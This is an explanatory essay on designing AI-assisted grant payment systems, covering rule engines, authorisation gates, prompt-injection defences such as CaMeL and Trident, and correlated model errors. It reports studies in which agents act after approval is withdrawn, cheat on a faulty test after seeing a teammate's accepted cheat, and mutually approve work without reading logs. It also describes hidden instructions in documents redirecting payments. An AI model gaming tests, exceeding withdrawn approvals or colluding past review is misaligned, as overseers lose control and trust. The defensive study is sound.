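The most serious objection to rules as code is that many rules don't have one exact meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for this, ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous term has several meanings. For example, "registered disability" might refer to a national register or to the grant office's own. A vague term has one meaning with unclear borders. If the grant rules let an officer waive the savings limit in cases of "exceptional hardship", there is no exact point at which hardship becomes exceptional.

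A language model can process a term that has several legitimate interpretations without difficulty, but in doing so it may settle on one and bypass the process by which people would normally argue about the meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse". In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue, so the model's interpretation of the phrase became, in practice, the district's policy.

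Officials settle ambiguities too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model does so for far more people at once, that its confident prose looks like a final answer, and that there is often no identifiable author or procedure for challenging its interpretation. The power to decide what a rule means thus moves from an accountable body to whoever designed or deployed the model. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

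A programmer who makes the engine check the national register has also chosen a meaning, but that choice applies to all applicants from a known date, and the body that owns the rules can read it before approving it. This advantage disappears if nobody notices the choice. The Korean transitional provision, for example, does not say clearly whether a company could still get the ordinary grace period after its protection ended, and Bae found no court or ministry that had decided the question. In the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results, the companies' statements matched one reading 130 times and the other 59 times. A program has to adopt one reading, and its results don't reveal that another existed. Each version of the rules should therefore come with a list of the interpretations it contains and who chose them.

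Vague terms need a different solution. German health insurers decide whether hospitals may perform certain procedures based partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the required number of cases, the share entitled to continue rose from 34% to 64% over four years. No fixed threshold could have reproduced those decisions. Replacing "exceptional hardship" with a list of three conditions would let software apply the grant office's rule, but it would also change the rule.

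The rule engine can instead treat the judgement as one of the stated facts. An officer fills in a field called "exceptional hardship" with "yes" or "no" and a reason. A model may collect the evidence on both sides but may not fill in the field. The engine returns "incomplete" until the officer has answered, then applies the rest of the rule.

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a similar division for health insurance. A model turns the policy text into explicit rules, for example that a live video consultation at home counts as covered virtual care. An engine finds the rule that matches a procedure, and a human reviewer makes the decision. Compared with using a model throughout, this division improved the F1 score by 4.5% and cut the cost of running models by 44%. When nearly every condition depends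 on judgement, though, coding the few fixed ones for an engine may not be worth the effort.

### What better models change

Accuracy used to be the simplest argument for a rule engine, but better models are weakening that argument. Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors on the spacecraft law, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made every decision in DGF-Bench correctly. If accuracy on clear rules and clean facts were the only concern, an office could reasonably drop the engine once it found no difference between the two in its own tests.

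A model's answers can also change when the rules have not. Suppose the office tests a model in March, and the provider changes it without notice in April. Two applicants with identical facts could then get different answers a month apart. This is a problem even if the April answer is correct, because the office won't know to review the March refusals. With a rule engine, the answer changes only when the version of the rules changes.

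An office could get some of this stability from a model by choosing a fixed version or running an open model on its own computers. However, providers can withdraw fixed versions, and even an unchanged model can respond differently to a small change in the prompt. The engine's verdicts can also shift if a model reads the bank statements, because an unannounced update to that model can change the savings figure the engine receives. The validator has to catch that change by comparing the figure with the source.

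The remaining argument for an engine is that people can contest its verdicts more effectively. If the engine refuses the higher limit because savings of 16,400 exceed 16,000, it can show that reason, and the applicant can dispute either the figure or the clause. If the clause is wrong, the office can correct that line, rerun all earlier cases and find everyone the error affected. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and a model has no single line to correct. Changing the prompt may fix one group of cases and break another, as it did for Opus 4.6.

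Separating the steps also helps the office find which one failed. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) built a scheduling assistant in which a model judged whether a request was complete and a fixed rule then chose between booking the meeting and asking a question. With Llama 3 8B, the assistant succeeded in 75% of cases where one detail was missing. Sun found from the records that the judgement and the rule were both right, but the part that wrote the question asked for details the user had already given. Restricting that part to the missing detail raised success to 100%. Sun tested only small models on artificial tasks, but a larger model that did everything in one step would be just as hard to diagnose as a small one.

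Contestability matters more because an engine repeats its mistakes. If the code tests for savings below 16,000 instead of savings up to 16,000, it will deny the higher limit to every disabled applicant with exactly 16,000 until someone corrects it. Models can repeat a mistake just as consistently, as the 70 wrong answers out of 70 show, but with an engine the office can find the faulty line and list the people who were wrongly refused.

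## What must stand between a decision and its effect?

The policy engine has returned a verdict that awards the grant applicant 400 and requires a signature, but no money has moved yet. Even if the verdict is correct, a faulty payment step could send the wrong amount, use the wrong account or pay twice. Payment takes five steps, each carried out by a different component.

| Step | Component | Grant case |
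|---|---|---|
| Propose | Language model | Chooses "pay award" from a fixed list of actions and names the case and the account |
| Decide | Policy engine | Allows 400 to that account, provided an officer signs |
| Issue | Authorisation service | After the officer signs, creates an authorisation for 400 to that account |
| Verify | Enforcement point | Compares the payment order with the authorisation |
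| Act | Payment system | Sends 400 and returns a receipt |

In Goujon's model, which separates these steps, the enforcement point makes five checks: the authorisation is genuine, the rules and signing keys behind it are still current, the order matches it exactly, the authorisation has not expired or been used, and the agent presenting it is not in quarantine. If any check fails, the payment does not go ahead. No agent can issue or extend its own authorisation.

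Goujon also requires the facts that support an authorisation to come from a component other than the agent proposing the action. What the agent reports about itself can only make the decision stricter. For example, if the model reports low confidence in the savings figure, the system can send the case to an officer, but high confidence can never remove the need for a signature.

A system that fails closed cannot act without a verdict, so it can do nothing if the policy engine is down for a day. Goujon therefore lets the system issue some narrow, short-lived authorisations in advance for acts of low or moderate risk. A grant office could use one to keep sending reminders about missing payslips during an outage, though payments would still have to wait.

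### A fixed list of actions

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, put the first part of this path into mathematical form. They define a finite action calculus as F = (A, T, P, σ):

- A is a finite set of action types. For the grant office, it might contain "request document", "send letter" and "pay award".
- T is a type system for the details of each action. It could require the amount to be a number and the account to be one in the case file.
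- P is a set of policy conditions, such as "awards above 300 have an officer's signature".
- σ is the authorisation function. It takes an action, its details and the context, such as who is asking and in which session, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The model writes its proposal in this notation. A policy checker that contains no language model then evaluates σ. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter, not the model, translates the proposal into a real instruction to the payment system.

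The command-gate theorem covers any gate that implements σ correctly, meaning that the gate is deterministic, contains no language model and achieves complete mediation. With such a gate, nothing the model writes can cause the system to execute an action outside A or an action for which σ returns "deny".

The theorem follows almost immediately from these assumptions. An action outside A has no adapter, so nothing can carry it out. An action in A runs only after σ returns "allow", and persuasive text doesn't change how σ works. Making the assumptions true is the hard part. Bhattarai and Vu list the components that people have to trust: the parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the software that labels and checks information flows, the adapters and the audit log. A mistake in any of them can undo the guarantee.

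*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of such a mistake can be. Its authorisation system let nothing unsafe through in 9,584 test cases when the descriptions of its tools were accurate. When the researchers wrongly marked tools that change data as read-only, it let through 9,302, although the program itself had no fault.

An incomplete set of rules can do similar damage. Suppose the finance department freezes payments to accounts under investigation for fraud. If the system loads only the grant rules, the engine correctly returns "allow" under those rules, but the payment breaks the finance department's rule. Wang, Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, argue in *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) that the list of required rules must come from an independent source, not from whatever is loaded. They tested parts of their design on 72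 scenarios with two existing policy engines. A later review found that both their gate and the separate program they used to check it could accept a payment request with a required field missing.

A finite list of action types suits some kinds of work better than others. A grant office may need only ten or twenty, and each can have strict rules for its details. If an agent uses a command line, a single action type called "run command" covers almost anything, so the list restricts the agent very little. Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that their calculus is too restrictive by pointing out that every deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that a written list at least makes the restrictions visible.

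### Authorised actions can still be wrong

The theorem guarantees that the system will not execute a forbidden action, but not that permitted actions are good. Bhattarai and Vu call the first property authorisation security and the second overall safety. In their example, a user who is allowed to send emails sends a harmful one.

The theorem also holds in the forged payslip example, where σ returns "allow", the officer signs, and the order matches the authorisation. It would hold even if the rule code contained a mistake, because σ would still allow and deny exactly as written.

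The gate also cannot check whether the person who signs has good judgement. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation monitor whose core has been proved correct by its developers in the proof checker Lean. The monitor checks that an approval exists and that the system uses it up, but its design assumes that the reviewer's judgement is sound.

Bhattarai and Vu present the gate as necessary but not sufficient. They propose tests for it, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% wrongful refusals and a typical decision time below 50 milliseconds, but they report no measurements. This result does not depend on another theorem in the paper, which concerns whether training alone can teach a model to separate commands from data.

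### What the signature covers

Suppose the officer approves a payment of 400 on Monday to the account on the application form. On Tuesday somebody changes the bank details, and on Wednesday the payment goes out. If the system has recorded only "award approved", the money goes to an account the officer never saw.

The authorisation therefore has to contain the case, the amount and the account. If the payment order arrives with different bank details, it fails the comparison, so the signature does not authorise the payment and an officer has to review it again. The change may be legitimate, for example because the recipient switched banks, but the enforcement point cannot verify that.

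European payment law has a similar requirement for customers who approve payments electronically. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the customer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. The law doesn't specify how to identify the payee, but an answer from the European Banking Authority lists the international account number as one option. For a grant office, the account number is the sensible choice, because a name alone would stay the same when the bank details change.

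*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval failures, all since fixed, in the widely used agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, something changed after approval, such as the content of an approved script, and the product still treated the approval as valid.

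Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment the effect becomes permanent. At that moment, a single approval must meet five conditions. It must still be in force, the facts behind it must still be current, and any earlier steps must be complete. The action must match the approval exactly, and the route it takes must still be open.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that the same approval be both live and based on the latest evidence. Suppose officer A signs for the award based on the March bank statement. When the April statement arrives, officer B signs based on that one, then withdraws the signature because of a large unexplained deposit. If the system checks separately for a live signature and for an approval that refers to the latest statement, A's signature passes the first check and B's passes the second. Both checks pass even though no officer who has seen the April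 statement still approves the award.

A model could in principle check for itself whether an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed halfway through. The prompt told the models to act only while the approval and its conditions held. Some runs included a notice of the change, and some gave the model a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how many of the 36 runs in each condition ended with an unauthorised change.

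| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. The first column is partly unfair to the models because they could not see some of the changes. But 14 of the 36 were visible through their ordinary tools, and in those 14 cases GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

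The three strongest models nearly always stopped when told about the change, but they differed much more in whether they checked for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. An enforcement point that looks up the approval every time removes the need to rely on the model to check. No unauthorised change went through with such an enforcement point in place, but this follows from the set-up, because the enforcement check and the scoring applied the same rule.

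Ordinary measures of success can fail to detect actions taken after approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew approval during three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

The proposal's machine-checked proofs assume that the policy lists every relevant fact, that the services certifying those facts are honest, and that every protected action passes through the check. When one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, the first can issue a short-lived reservation that the second uses up as it pays. If an officer withdraws the signature after the reservation is issued, the payment may still go through, because the reservation can remain valid until it expires.

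### Which changes matter?

An approval that lapsed whenever anything changed would be useless. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a simulated 30-tonne excavator that takes instructions from a language model. Their system ties each approval to one exact movement, allows it once and checks it again just before the machine moves. But the arm drifts by a few millimetres between approval and movement.

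When the check required exactly the same position, it rejected 24 of 120 harmless commands. With a tolerance of 10 millimetres, it accepted all 120 and still let none of the 552 attacks through. However, 48 of those attacks could not have led to an unauthorised movement under any of the gates tested.

The grant office needs its own version of the tolerance. A corrected spelling in the applicant's street name should not void the signature. A new amount, account or payee should void it, as should a new edition of the rules that affects the award. The body that owns the rules should decide which changes void a signature. If developers list too few, money can go to the wrong place, and if they list too many, officers will repeatedly have to re-sign the same awards.

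### One approval, one payment

The payment system can pay the applicant twice even when the authorisation matches the payment exactly. The usual remedy is a single-use token, an electronic ticket that the payment system cancels on first use, but Xu and colleagues show why this isn't enough. An agent has permission for one transfer of $500, and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The agent treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. The system issues a new token for the same approval, and because that token hasn't been used, a second $500 leaves the account.

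Agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs with three families of models. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. These repeats can happen without an attacker, and retrying after a failure is normally good behaviour.

Xu and colleagues solve the problem with a lasting record of each approval instead of each token. The record holds the action, the officer's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen, which for the grant is one. It moves through three states:

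1. **Issued:** the approval exists and nobody has used it.
2. **Prepared:** the system has admitted one payment and given it a fixed reference number. A second request cannot enter this state.
3. **Committed:** the payment system has returned a receipt with the same reference number.

If the confirmation gets lost, the system tries again with the same reference number. If the payment system checks for repeated numbers, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Otherwise it may pay twice, and no record kept by the grant office can prevent that. The office should find out whether its payment system makes this check before it connects an agent.

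The record worked in 12,000 tests in which Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process, provided the receiving system recognised repeated reference numbers. An ordinary database on a server did as well as their own design when it kept the same information, so an office does not need a special product. However, its software must be able to tell when two differently written requests mean the same payment. In their tests, the software failed to match 0.9% of such pairs with rules written for each tool, compared with 13.9% without them.

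### No other route to the money

All of these checks can be bypassed if the payment system also accepts orders from somewhere else. The office may have an old page for uploading batches of payments, or an administrator's password that a developer once stored for testing. *CONTINUITY* (2026) tested this kind of bypass by opening a direct route around its own controls. The forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal route still worked.

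Complete mediation therefore starts with an inventory of every way to cause a payment, including unused ones. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) suggests a sturdier arrangement for cloud systems, in which a single broker holds the right to make changes and resources reject any credential the broker did not issue. In the grant office, this would disable a forgotten upload page automatically, because the payment system would no longer accept the page's password.

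The approval feature in an agent framework may not provide complete mediation. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks. Five of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch of work that required approval. Another action that the agent had started in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding.

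In the grant office, an agent might ask for approval of the payment and send the award letter in the same step. If the officer then rejects the payment, the applicant will already have received a letter promising 400.

With real models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate depended heavily on the task, because the leak requires the model to start several actions at once. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. An office could easily test its system for weeks without seeing it. Khan also found actions that completed after the framework had reported a timeout or a cancellation.

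Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until somebody has decided whether to allow it. In tests on all six frameworks, the gate blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each change. It refused no legitimate changes on the customer-service tasks. These results depend on every action passing through the gate, which the developer has to arrange.

Holding an action is also better than immediately allowing or refusing it. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only release or refuse actions will either block legitimate work or let attacks through, because it often lacks the information to decide immediately. The award of 400 is a natural case for holding, since the payment is neither allowed nor forbidden until the officer has reviewed it. If the officer refuses the payment, the system has to tell the agent, which may otherwise carry on as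 if the applicant had been paid.

### Jing's benchmark

Few studies measure the whole path from decision to effect. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* does so for a design that divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. Its author, Qishuai Jing, tested the design on 313 cases in which an agent tries to act on a Windows computer: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised dangerous actions, 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approval, and 32 cases in which Jing deliberately broke part of the system.

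Jing compared eight configurations. Five of them show the main pattern:

| Configuration | Disguised harmful actions that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, plus a check of file contents before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

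The middle column covers the 117 disguised actions that could have run. A sandbox is an operating system feature that limits what a program can change. The last two configurations differ only in the sandbox, so it accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The gate has to recognise a dangerous command, and people can write the same command in many ways. The sandbox blocks forbidden changes to files however the command is written. Jing notes that crediting the four roles with the final figure would confuse the design with the environment it runs in.

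A grant office's equivalent of the sandbox is a limit in the payment system itself. If the office's bank account is limited to 400 per payment, a mistake in the policy engine cannot cause a payment of 40,000.

The 7.7% came from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran the relevant commands against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that allowed a clear judgement took effect (7.6%). The close match is partly luck, because these were not the five commands the simulation had predicted, and one of them was a genuine escape from the sandbox. A direct comparison is more convincing, because without the sandbox 45 of 88 commands went from refused to executed and none went from executed to refused.

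The headline figure excludes the full system's separate "false allow" rate, which was 23.0%, down from 100% without controls. Jing counts every request for human approval as granted, as if the agent had approved itself. That is reasonable for an agent running unattended, but a careful officer might lower both rates.

The gate refused none of the 54 ordinary tasks, but the sandbox wrongly refused six because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. The first count was 11 refusals, but Jing found on review that the simulation had mistaken five harmless reading tasks for attempts to write. A grant office could create a similar mismatch in limits by letting its policy engine award 400 while its payment system stops at 350. An applicant awarded 400 would then have a valid award but receive no money.

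Jing also tested a prompt alone, instructing Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval before anything dangerous. Each model judged 150 cases five times. They let through 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the disguised harmful actions, respectively. Claude Opus 5 blocked one of the 30 ordinary tasks, and the other two blocked none. All five answers matched in only 49 to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

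The comparison with the full system is rough. The models were tested on 150 cases and the system on all 313. The scoring also counts a model that stops to ask for confirmation as having gone ahead, which hurts the models badly. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. With a person there to answer, the prompt would have looked considerably better. The system is also one independent researcher's, tested on that researcher's own benchmark on a single computer. The direction of the result is believable, given how often instructions failed in other studies, but the size of the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

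The four defects that Jing found along the way may be the most useful part for anyone building such a path:

- A programming error made the gate refuse every request of two kinds. It looked like strictness, so the overall figures did not reveal it.
- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so it stayed valid when the file changed.
- An approval worked more than once.
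- The audit log lost entries when several programs wrote to it at the same time.

Jing found all four by running the tests and checking what happened, for instance whether a decoy file was still there afterwards. Reviewing the design had revealed none of them. When the system checked the file's contents just before execution, it blocked 90.3% of altered or misused approvals, up from 61.3%. Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked repeats from 77.8% to 100%. With parts of it deliberately broken, the system still failed closed in only 87.5% of cases.

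A grant office can run tests of this kind with a dummy applicant and its own bank account. It can change the bank details after the officer has signed, submit the same authorisation twice, or switch off the service that verifies signatures, then check whether any money has arrived in the account.

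## Are the layers still separate when each is a language model?

A grant office could put a language model in every layer. One copy would extract the savings figure, a second would validate it, a third would apply the rules and a fourth would approve the payment. A diagram of the system would still show separate layers, but they might differ only in their prompts. Two layers can differ in their instructions, in their information and permissions, or in their sources of error.

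| What differs | Grant case | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One copy of a model extracts the savings; another copy looks for mistakes | Very little, because both copies can misread the same blurred scan |
| Information and permissions | The model that reads uploaded documents cannot start a payment | The damage that a mistaken or manipulated model can do |
| Sources of error | A model reads the savings; the bank confirms the balance | The number of mistakes that get past both |

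### Two checks, fifty errors

Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. Two checks examine every decision, and each catches 80% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the first check leaves 10 errors and the second catches 8 of those, leaving 2. If both checks miss the same errors, all 10 remain despite the expense of the second check.

Most pairs of checks are somewhere in between. If φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the number of wrong decisions left is:

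50 × (0.2 × 0.2 + φ × 0.2 × 0.8)

A correlation of 0.5 leaves 6 errors. Permissions don't change this count, but they can limit the loss from each error. If 10 errors remain and all are wrong payments, a payment system that caps each payment at 400 limits the office's loss to 4,000. If the approving model could also set the amount, there would be no such limit.

### Models that see different things

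A payslip with a hidden instruction is most dangerous when the model that reads it can also act. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a blog post by Willison (2023), proposes splitting these abilities between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and has tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. A controller made of ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "$VAR2", and the privileged model sees only the names. It can tell the controller to show $VAR2 to the officer without knowing what $VAR2 contains. The privileged model can see an answer itself only if the answer comes from a fixed list, which software can check before passing it on.

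Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

It also has a gap, which Google DeepMind researchers pointed out when they presented their own system, CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains the gap and their solution in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The quarantined model cannot act, but it can return a false value. Suppose an officer asks for payment to the account given in the applicant's latest letter. A hidden line in the letter could make the quarantined model return a different account number, and the privileged model would use that number without seeing it.

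In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program before the letter is read. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A rule can then allow payments only to trusted accounts, so if the account number came from an uploaded letter, the interpreter stops the payment or sends it to the officer. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people have to write and maintain these rules, and that users who receive too many approval requests may approve them without reading them.

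Fixing the program in advance is a problem when the next step depends on what the documents contain. If a bank statement mentions a second account, for example, the office needs a statement for that account too, but the program was written before anyone could know to request it.

*Trident* allows the plan to change. One model holds the plan, one reads the data and one writes the policy, and a deterministic monitor checks every output. The planning model can send queries to the data model, but it receives an answer only if the possible answers form a fixed, finite list. "Does this statement mention another account?" has two possible answers, so the answer counts as one bit. A choice among three accounts on file counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The planning model can pass on free text and amounts but cannot read them.

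The monitor counts these bits against an influence budget, β. A second budget, σ, covers what the planner learns from whether its requests succeed. The designers proved, and checked in Lean, that an attacker who controls the outside data can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) visible courses of action. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the visible course of action.

They tested the system on 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, the agent had to decide its next step from material containing an attack. The table gives the results for the worst case, in which the testers granted every request for approval.

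| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Trident | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% |

No attack in these runs succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Attacks designed against Trident raised the worst-case rate for GPT-4.1 to 10.0%. CaMeL let no attacks through, but it completed only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1.

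In each test, the same model filled all three roles. The planner, the data reader and the policy writer were therefore likely to share most of their weaknesses, and the protection had to come from what each could see and do. Results from a rival system, Progent, support this explanation. Its policy-writing model reads the results of tool calls, and when the testers approved every policy update, 7.0 to 41.8% of attacks succeeded.

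The mathematical bound contributed less than the other protections. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, and even 24 bits in total allow about 17 million courses of action. The designers set the budgets so high that they never stopped a run, and credit the results to the sealed text, the policies and the user's review.

Trident also makes the agent less useful when nobody is attacking. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed about 61% of the tasks, compared with about 86% without a defence. The designers used older models because the newest ones resist this type of attack, so Trident's benefit for the newest models is unknown. Trident also doesn't check whether a document is true, so a forged payslip could still mislead the planner.

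### Nine judges, about two votes

Restricting information does not prevent mistakes that every model would make from the same evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

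The effective number of votes depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors. For k judges it is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges gave 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge clearly beat the panel.

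Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. If the misses of the grant office's two checks were as strongly correlated as the judges' errors, the checks would leave about 5 wrong decisions instead of 2. This comparison is rough because Kohli measured errors across all the pairs, not misses among decisions already known to be wrong.

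Changing the instructions hardly helped. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Using models from different providers helped only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

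*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, applied the same formula and found a larger benefit from mixing families. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt did better than any single judge, but was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. An office that wants two model reviewers should therefore choose them from different families, but shouldn't count them as two independent reviewers.

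Part of Kohli's result may come from ambiguous sentences, where the models share a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But the panel still gave only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with definite answers. Most of the models are now old. People also share errors, but to a lesser extent, as groups of ten gave an estimated four to six votes on the same data.

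Two checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same errors. For example, confirming a balance with the bank can expose a forged statement that a model would miss. An office can measure this overlap by planting errors and counting how many get past both checks.

### Who checks the whole decision?

Besides making correlated errors, reviewers may fail to do the review at all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens when agents work in a team. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both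 targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So an office can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

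Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility the main cause. Each programmer looked after one module. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence from the news task was weaker.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was a document stating the safety requirements, combined with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and authorised to change any part of it. With both, the sepsis teams performed within the range of single agents. In the news task, the remedy closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part.

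Instructions can determine whether any agent carries out a check, but they don't make the check independent. After the best intervention, nine agents were about as safe as one.

A real objection to dividing a decision into layers is that each layer has a narrow job, so all of them can miss the same check. In a grant office run by models, the extractor could leave the search for a second bank account to the validator, while the validator skips it as something retrieval has already done. Ordinary software at least runs its assigned test every time. But no layer's own test shows whether the final award is right, so the office should also test the whole system and make one named person responsible for the results.

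### Cheating spreads through shared records

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions told the agents not to write code just to get past a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

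Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, although nearly every record marked it as rejected. The record still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had marked the cheat as accepted.

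The setting encourages cheating, because no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But a validator can create similar pressure, and a model may attach an irrelevant document just to clear an error. Other agents could copy the trick if they can read the accepted cases. The simplest precaution is to give each agent only its own case and the validator's errors for that case. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread. However, agents with an empty record and no message about how acceptance works cheated in only 4 of 68 cases.

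### Can agents approve one another's requests?

Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, argues that separation of duties breaks down among agents. A person cannot approve their own request, but an agent can send its request through another agent. Suppose one agent is allowed to draft payment instructions, another to check their format, and a third to submit checked instructions. Each permission looks harmless, but together they let the agents make payments, which nobody authorized them to do.

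Two human clerks can also collude, but they are different people and each risks losing a job. Two agents may be copies of one model, with the same tendencies.

Agents can start approving each other's work against the rules without planning it together. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work over repeated rounds. They were allowed to approve it only after reading the other's complete log, but the messages were too short to carry one. Because rewards favoured approval, many pairs began to approve without the log. After Cahyono announced that the rewards had stopped, pairs of the three models tested still approved without the log in 56%, 97% and 100% of rounds. When one agent was replaced with a different model while the rewards continued, mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

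The agents could follow the rule once they were able to send complete logs, and the effect was immediate. Those with a history of improper approvals then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A model that validates income therefore needs the payslip itself, because a summary from the model that extracted the income would leave it in the same position as Cahyono's agents before they could send complete logs.

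Kovrr's solution puts proposing and approving agents in separate tiers and blocks every path by which one could delegate to the other. But if the approving agent is a language model, it can still make the same mistake as the proposer.

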